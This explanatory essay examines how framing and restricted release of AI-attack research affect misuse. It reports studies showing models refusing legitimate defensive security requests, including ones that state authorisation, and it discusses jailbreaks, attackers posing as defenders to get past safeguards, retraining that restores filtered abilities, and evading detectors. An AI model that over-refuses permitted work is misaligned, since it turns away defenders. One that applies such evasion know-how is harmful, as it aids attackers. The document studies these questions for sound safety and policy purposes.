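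### Descriptions of AI behaviour in pretraining

The experiments so far began with models already trained on much of the web. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. For some models they removed most text about AI from the training data. For others they added invented news stories, research papers and fiction, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faces a dangerous choice and makes either the right or the wrong one. They then gave the models thousands of two-option questions and counted how often each chose the misaligned option.

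| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added stories | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Many of the good stories described an AI that considers the harmful action and then rejects it, and they worked much better than removing the subject of misconduct. So a model's inclinations can depend more on how a text treats bad behaviour than on whether the text mentions it.

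The stories of bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, adding six points on situations they covered and nothing on others. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to train away later. However, some increase remained when they added the bad stories only near the end of training.

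This is encouraging for people who publish warnings about AI. But Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, and choosing between two written options is very different from taking an action. They also found that the good stories did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. This fits a later result from Jose and Stastny, whose model endorsed what it had read but still behaved worse.

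Across these experiments, framing often changed how a model tended to behave, sometimes in the wrong direction, but there is no sign that it removed an ability. An attacker only needs the model to have the ability, because requests, jailbreaks and retraining can all change how it tends to behave. A model that learned an attack technique from a carefully worded warning could therefore be as useful to an attacker as one that learned it from a criminal forum.

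### Removing the content

If framing leaves the ability in place, a developer can try removing the material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9% of the training documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program to check whether their content was dangerous. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the remaining documents.

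The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the dangerous subject matter, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, but the models still did worse than an unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining.

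The researchers also had a model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information and used the corrupted versions in training, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further. This was not convincingly better than removal alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about the subject made the models better at guessing the answers.

Removal fails when somebody supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could find and use it. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. A filtered model can therefore still explain a write-up that a user pastes in. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who can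 look the information up don't need a model to find it, so the model's contribution may be small. This argument is stronger for facts than for exploits, because models can also rebuild missing code.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied the idea to hacking in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro for download, it removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and practice exercises, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version trained without these measures. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model had scored 33%.

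Removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Exploiting software draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas the biology tests mostly required specific facts. That probably explains much of the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*, although Moonshot may also have filtered less thoroughly. Moonshot planned to make the model downloadable by 4 November, after which anyone could try to retrain it. The two scores don't show how much of the missing skill retraining would restore.

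A filter based on content removes a defender's analysis along with a criminal's manual because both contain the same terms. It therefore reduces D, the harm that defenders avert, as well as uplift. Moonshot argues that open models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, but those organisations would use the same ability that Moonshot reduced.

### Refusals of defensive requests

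Most hosted models still have the knowledge, and their safeguard is to refuse requests that look dangerous, so the user's framing matters. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects defenders, using 2,390 legitimate prompts from an American student competition in which teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most important work, at 44% for making systems harder to attack and 34% for analysing malware, compared with 0% for reading logs.

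Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. A newer model could be just as unhelpful. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five. Five runs is a very small sample, and stressing such failures helps the paper's argument for specialised security models.

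Saying that the work was authorised didn't help the students. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned their role more often when a request sounded dangerous, so Campbell and colleagues also resubmitted prompts with the statement removed. Refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but they appear to have rewritten only prompts that a model had already refused, and some of those would have succeeded on a second try without any changes.

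Models in the study refused half of the prompts that combined a statement of authorisation with words such as "exploit". This is the study's most striking figure, but it is the least reliable because it is based on only about ten prompts, judging from the published percentages.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers have also claimed a defensive purpose. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to get past safeguards. Some suspicion would be reasonable. About 6% of the students' prompts stated authorisation. Suppose that honest users claim to be defenders at the same rate and, with invented numbers, that 1% of all security requests come from attackers and half of the attackers make the same claim. A request with such a claim then has about an 8% chance of coming from an attacker, compared with 1% for security requests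 overall. But the other 92% come from honest people, so a model that refuses every request with such a claim will mostly turn away defenders.

Framing can also change a model's answer when the request itself hasn't changed. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two requests that differ only in their introduction, one of which three leading models refused while complying with the other. The paper recommends judging requests by their content instead: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how technically difficult the task is. Under such a policy, stating a purpose would do little to change the answer, whether the user was an attacker lying or a defender telling the truth.

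A disclaimer in a write-up might make a model more or less likely to explain the text or turn it into working code when asked, and nobody seems to have measured which. This is one of the few ways wording alone could change what an attacker achieves, because the model might refuse work that the attacker can't do unaided. Any protection would be unreliable, since the attacker can delete the disclaimer before pasting in the rest or use a downloaded model with its safeguards removed.

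## Information-hazard arguments and restricted release in AI safety research

AI safety researchers have argued less about how to word attack write-ups than about whether to publish them and who should see them, because an attacker who has a prompt or dataset can delete its disclaimer. Many of their arguments come from computer security and biology, and some don't apply well to AI.

### The case for publishing

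Authors who publish an attack on an AI model often argue that attackers already know it, and for jailbreak prompts this is frequently true. But Shevlane and Dafoe consider what defenders already know as well as what attackers know. If everybody already knows about an attack, describing it again doesn't warn defenders either, so the author needs another reason to print the working text.

A related claim is that attackers would soon find the attack anyway. The PHP case supports this for skilled teams, since Chainguard says it found the problem in a night after hearing little more than the product's name. The claim is less convincing for other attackers, because a spy agency that discovers a method has good reason to keep it secret, so ordinary criminals do not benefit from the discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable, and how readily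 attackers share what they know.

Even if attackers are certain to rediscover an attack, that is no reason to publish it immediately. Suppose attackers would need six months to find a jailbreak and the model's provider needs two weeks to block it. Publishing at once would give attackers two weeks to use the jailbreak, and waiting until it is blocked would remove most of that benefit.

Authors also argue that defenders can't fix what they can't see. That is correct, but only the people who can fix the weakness need to see the attack, and for a hosted model that may be one company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Where that is so, publication may be the only way to get a fix, and a working channel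 for private reports would remove much of the reason to publish. A private report to one provider still wouldn't help other developers whose models have the same weakness.

Outsiders need to be able to repeat an attack, because otherwise a researcher can exaggerate it and a provider can deny it. This makes the objection that secrecy prevents replication harder to answer. But replication requires only that someone independent has the material, so it can be released to a much smaller audience than everyone on the internet.

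### The case for withholding

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that each part of a publication helps different people, which is more precise than the claim, often made by people who favour withholding, that novices gain most from a published attack. A new scientific insight helps capable attackers who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less capable attackers, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run the model) help people who can't afford the training.

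Leaving out code mainly holds back novices, while leaving out the central idea could also hold back experts. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that jailbroken models helped beginners learn hacking, so the argument that withholding material holds back novices is better supported for ready-made exploit code than for jailbreak prompts.

Another reason to withhold details of an attack is that some systems, such as downloaded models, can't be repaired. But people who rely on such a model still need to know it is weak so they can choose another or add protection. An author can usually report how often the safeguards fail without revealing how to make them fail.

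The remaining argument is that warnings draw attention to an attack. If this is right, defensive wording could help attackers more, even when a write-up contains no technical detail. The best-known evidence, discussed below, comes from biological weapons.

### GPT-2's staged release

The AI field first argued about restricted release on a large scale in 2019. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model in November.

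According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the intervals between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also shared models with outside partners, and it predicted in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that combining staged release with such partnerships would probably be a foundation of responsible publication in AI. Policy specialists mostly approved, but many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its work.

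Two master's students at Brown University instead published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding the model back was futile. Another researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers. Persuasion failed with the students, and a single public copy is enough to end a restriction.

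By November, the full model offered little that wasn't already public. In a survey reported in OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Other groups had also released larger models. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat and that motivated people could build such models themselves.

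This doesn't establish that the delay prevented misuse, because the model may not have been very useful to attackers. The delay did give partners time to study the risks and OpenAI time to build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. The company didn't think that was accurate enough to use alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in 100 came from the model, only about 16% of the flagged texts would be machine-written. OpenAI published the detector to help research, while conceding that adversaries could use it to evade detection.

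Opinions of the experiment remained divided. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said the field needed historical examples of how to handle risky research and had to create them itself. OpenAI first offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through a waiting list and ran it on its own computers, which let it cut off users. It couldn't do that with GPT-2 once people had downloaded the model.

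### Why software's openness may not suit AI

OpenAI described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics drew on the same field to argue against it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that researchers often delay publishing a software flaw for only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason for openness.

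The clearest case of defensive framing was Grover, a model researchers at the University of Washington built to generate fake news. They argued that attackers could easily make their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. They published the code for building Grover but at first gave the larger model only to researchers who asked by email. Several months later, they released that model to everyone.

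Shevlane and Dafoe examine whether the borrowed arguments hold for AI. On the attackers' side, they consider whether attackers could get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it or learning it from one another, and whether attackers can use what they read. Their ability to use it depends on whether they follow research at all, how much money and expertise they still need, and whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

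A publication can help defenders by giving them ideas for a solution or by warning them of a problem. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse. Either way, defenders benefit only if a good solution exists and can spread without too much expense or effort.

Knowledge can therefore heavily favour either attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge, which helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. Software flaws are near the other extreme, because makers can usually fix them quickly.

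They argue that AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People identify one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit as they would patch software. Automatic detection might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt. When Grover's makers used a detector to filter out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector had trained on many similar articles.

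The final consideration is who would have made the discovery anyway. Large internet platforms do much of the defending, and they employ many AI researchers, so they may not need the publication. Most attackers have far less expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. This isn't a general case for secrecy, because they leave out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories.

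Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Shevlane and Dafoe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closest to an opposing view, since they want AI to adopt a disclosure system like the one computer security built decades ago. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mostly about using AI against people, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave write about attacks on AI models. The table applies two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to both kinds of problem.

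| Problem | Can somebody fix it? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Usually, and often completely | Over days or months, as owners install it |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Usually, though altered prompts may still work | At once, from the provider |
| Jailbreak of a downloaded model | Only in a later version | It doesn't reach existing copies |
| Imitated voice | Only by changing how people check identity | Slowly, from one organisation to the next |

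A jailbreak of a hosted model resembles a software flaw, so private disclosure followed by publication suits it fairly well. The same jailbreak of a downloaded model is more like the weakness in master-keyed locks. Open publication can therefore be reasonable for a hosted model but harmful for a downloaded one, even when the prompt and the disclaimer are identical.

### Redacting the H5N1 papers

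Biologists had already tried to publish a study without its most dangerous details. In 2011, two teams submitted papers describing how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Both teams defended the research as safe and important. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers, although the board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

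In December 2011, all 23 board members voted to recommend that *Science* and *Nature* remove key details and give them only to researchers who needed them. A stronger statement of purpose would not have made the details harder to use. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that the journals and researchers agreed. *Science* made this conditional on the government producing a written plan for supplying the missing details to "all those responsible scientists who request it".

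No workable plan emerged. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency willing to take on the job. American policy didn't provide for such a mechanism either. Under a 1985 directive, the government could only classify research or let scientists publish it freely, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*.

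In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. The board reconsidered revised versions in March and reversed its decision, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. It did so partly because of the practical obstacles and partly because its members had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed.

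The redaction never took place, so the dispute is not evidence about how much it would have hindered an attacker. The dispute does show that restricting details requires an organisation that can hold them, check applicants and answer requests, and that setting one up during a dispute is very difficult. Redaction would also have come too late to hide the main result. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Ron Fouchier, one of the lead researchers, had already announced it at a conference.

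Such disputes have usually ended in publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that editors and advisers eventually decided to publish in four prominent disputes over dangerous viruses, including this one. Holtcamp describes another case. In 2005, the US health department asked a journal not to print a paper on a possible attack on the milk supply. The researchers wanted to show how to protect the supply, but their defensive purpose didn't reassure the department. The journal published the paper and argued that open inquiry makes the public safer.

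The American government later began reviewing such experiments before paying for them, and its 2013 rules for H5N1 required that researchers expect to share the results broadly. Before building an attack, AI researchers could likewise decide what they would be willing to release, while they can still choose a safer experiment.

### Warnings that reach attackers

The standard evidence that warnings draw attention is a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, to the group's military chief. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. In the translation printed in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, al-Zawahiri writes that his side had not been aware of biological weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy did this, in his account, by voicing concern again and again about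 how easy they were to make.

The quotation is accurate but weaker evidence than it looks, because al-Zawahiri was listing important facts from a book he had been reading and may not have been giving a careful account of how his own group became interested. Former CIA director George Tenet traced that interest to a Japanese cult's nerve-gas attack in 1995. The Combating Terrorism Center's article suggests the warning may have been a 1997 television appearance in which the American defence secretary held up a bag of sugar to illustrate the danger of anthrax.

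If the message is right, public warnings increased n, the number of people trying, without improving their chance of success. The programme is believed to have failed. The warnings al-Zawahiri mentioned were about how dangerous the weapons were and how easy they were to make, so wording alone could have increased n. Attack write-ups carry the same risk when they stress how cheap and simple an attack is.

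In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company reported that they had used software that designs medicines to propose toxic molecules. They did this while preparing a talk for a conference on weapons control. Within six hours the software had listed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. They didn't make any of them. They left details of their method out of the published article, though reviewers could see them, and called the result a wake-up call for their field.

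That redaction removed the data but left the idea, which can be a hazard by itself in Bostrom's scheme. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a critical response, argues that the article exaggerated the threat, since the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. This is an argument about p₀. If it is right, the article gave attackers little, but its warning was also less valuable to defenders.

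The alarming presentation evidently reached policymakers. The researchers briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, and one of them, Filippa Lentzos, thought the work could be a useful starting point for policy. The presentation also attracted the popular press, so the idea reached many more people than a conference talk would have. Nobody has measured how many of them, if any, were attackers. A private briefing could have informed officials without the publicity, though it would have done less to alert other drug-discovery companies.

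### Managed access to the protein-design study

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, had the distribution system that the H5N1 papers lacked. It reported that AI software could redesign dangerous proteins so that the safety checks at companies that make DNA to order didn't reliably recognise them. The researchers worked confidentially with those companies and others for ten months and helped write patches that greatly improved detection. They delayed publication until the patches were in wide use, as Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes.

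They then had to decide how much to publish. Some of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts they consulted wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. The team decided to publish the paper but sort the data and code into tiers by hazard. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive tiers.

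Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. The plan allows IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and includes a procedure for transferring it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

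The study shows that managed access is practical when somebody plans and pays for it. It is much less clear whether it reduces misuse. The patches, the delay and the restricted data all protect against the same attackers, so even if no attacks occurred, we couldn't tell which of these measures had helped. The researchers tested open-source design software, so a skilled team might be able to repeat the work without applying for access. Microsoft's account also gives no figures for applications, refusals or leaks.

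Other proposals would apply restricted access more widely. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would restrict access to the tools themselves, in tiers based on each tool's risk. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends tiered platforms that record who has used sensitive data. Such records could help investigators trace a leak.

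### Non-disclosure at AI safety organisations

Some AI safety organisations have gone further and withheld research by default. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI under control, announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". *2018 in review* (2019) describes this as the policy for MIRI's research overall. Under such a rule, researchers keep their work private unless they have a reason to publish it. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes MIRI's later shift in emphasis towards policy and public outreach.

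A more detailed set of rules came from Conjecture, an AI safety company headed by Connor Leahy, who had once threatened to release his copy of GPT-2. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only named people may know about a secret project, and only certain groups may know about a private one. Any employee can ask for a new project to start as secret, and the default is to agree. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company consent.

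The rules cover advances in AI capabilities, such as faster ways to train a model, rather than attacks. They are still a useful contrast to defensive framing because they depend entirely on who receives the information. Conjecture also treats some well-known techniques as sensitive. Employees may not reveal that the company uses or is interested in a published training method, because that would draw attention to the method. People raise the same concern about al-Zawahiri's message.

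Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy has drawbacks, since most ideas are valuable only when shared and asking many colleagues about a problem helps a lot. It still wanted to keep each secret within a small group because leaks become more likely as more people know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%.

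### What the MLCommons benchmark withholds

Releasing a jailbreak benchmark, a standard test of how well models resist jailbreak prompts, always involves a conflict between openness and safety. JailbreakBench publishes its attack prompts so that others can reproduce its results. SORRY-Bench controls access to its dataset, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, keeps its attacks secret. In 2025 MLCommons explained that it was "following cybersecurity norms". GPT-2's critics had cited the same norms in favour of openness.

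The consortium set out fuller rules in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report tests of eight downloadable models on 264 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. The main result for each model is its "resilience gap":

Resilience gap = safe responses to plain requests − safe responses under attack

Across all the models, safe responses fell from 88.9% to 81.4%, a gap of about 7.6 percentage points.

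To decide what to release, Maple and colleagues distinguish information that only records that a weakness exists from information that "materially reduces the effort, expertise, or resources required to exploit it". They also consider how severe the weakness is, whether anyone can fix it, whether the attack works on other systems and how easily people could use it at scale. Because nobody can take back a published result, they judge each release by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

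| Material | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and gap; combined results by type of harm and type of attack | Each model's results by type of harm or type of attack |
| Attacks | The categories and how they are defined | The particular attacks, the prompts and the code |
| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, instructions and thresholds |

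The test is close to the definition of uplift, since it compares what an attacker needs with and without the information. It does not consider the author's purpose, so adding a disclaimer would not change the result. Its weakness is that "materially" has no threshold. The effort saved also depends on the reader. The name of an attack category may be useless to a novice but save an expert some searching, particularly one with an AI model that can supply the missing details.

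MLCommons also had reasons besides misuse to withhold prompts and results. Developers could train their models on published prompts and get better scores without making the models safer. Some of the results were also too imprecise to publish. The benchmark has 24 requests for each type of harm, so if a model responds unsafely to about 10% of plain requests, the margin of error for one type is roughly plus or minus 12 percentage points. The automated judge also makes errors. MLCommons plans to publish more detailed results for individual models once it can include proper margins of error, but for weapons of mass destruction it expects to publish only results combined across models.

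Content that sexually exploits children shows why a fixed rule would be unsatisfactory. It has no lawful use, which may favour maximum secrecy, but child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The consortium therefore expects to publish those results in future. The organisations can use a model's failure rate without seeing the attack.

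### Who decides, who is shut out and what leaks

Restricted access gives a lot of power to whoever grants it. OpenAI decided for itself what to release of GPT-2, and Conjecture gives one coordinator a large role in deciding what is secret. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid argued, in an article that Holtcamp cites, that scientists may be poor judges of danger because they generally lack training in security. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist who opposed the H5N1 experiments, told Holtcamp that oversight had to come from the public and policymakers. Government review is also limited, because a country can classify only its own research. An independent committee like the one at IBBIS seems a reasonable compromise if applicants can find out why it refused them.

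Vetting is likely to be hardest on outsiders. A committee that checks affiliations will approve a university professor more easily than a self-taught researcher or a small company abroad, even though outsiders like these find many real flaws. Those who are refused access can't study the attack, so they can't defend against it.

The MLCommons results illustrate how restricted release makes replication harder. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. The models may have been robust or may have misunderstood the altered requests, or the automated judge may have made mistakes. An outsider would need the prompts and responses to find out which, but MLCommons shares them only with authorised auditors and researchers. MLCommons does report a review of its attack code, but one of its own member organisations carried it out. A review by somebody with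 no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

Leaks become more likely as more people get access. The table extends Conjecture's calculation, using invented leak rates and assuming that each reader acts independently.

| Approved readers | Chance that each leaks in a year | Still secret after one year | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 97% | 86% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 82% | 37% |
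| 30 | 1% | 74% | 22% |
| 200 | 1% | 13% | Almost never |

A leak matters more the longer the attack keeps working. A small group can probably keep a prompt for a hosted model secret until the provider blocks it, which may take only a few weeks. An attack on a downloaded model has to stay secret for as long as people use the model, which could be years. Restricted access is therefore most likely to fail when the attack can't be fixed. Even then, it may delay the least skilled attackers, and the delay is more useful if users move to safer models in the meantime.

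There is no good evidence yet on how much misuse restricted access prevents. OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2, but perhaps there would have been little without restrictions. The H5N1 restriction never took effect. Criminals obtained pirated copies of restricted testing tools such as Cobalt Strike, which shows that popular material can leak, but not how much more misuse there would have been if anyone could have downloaded it legally. Organisations that manage access could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how many people apply, how many they refuse, what has leaked and how long outsiders take to rebuild the withheld material.
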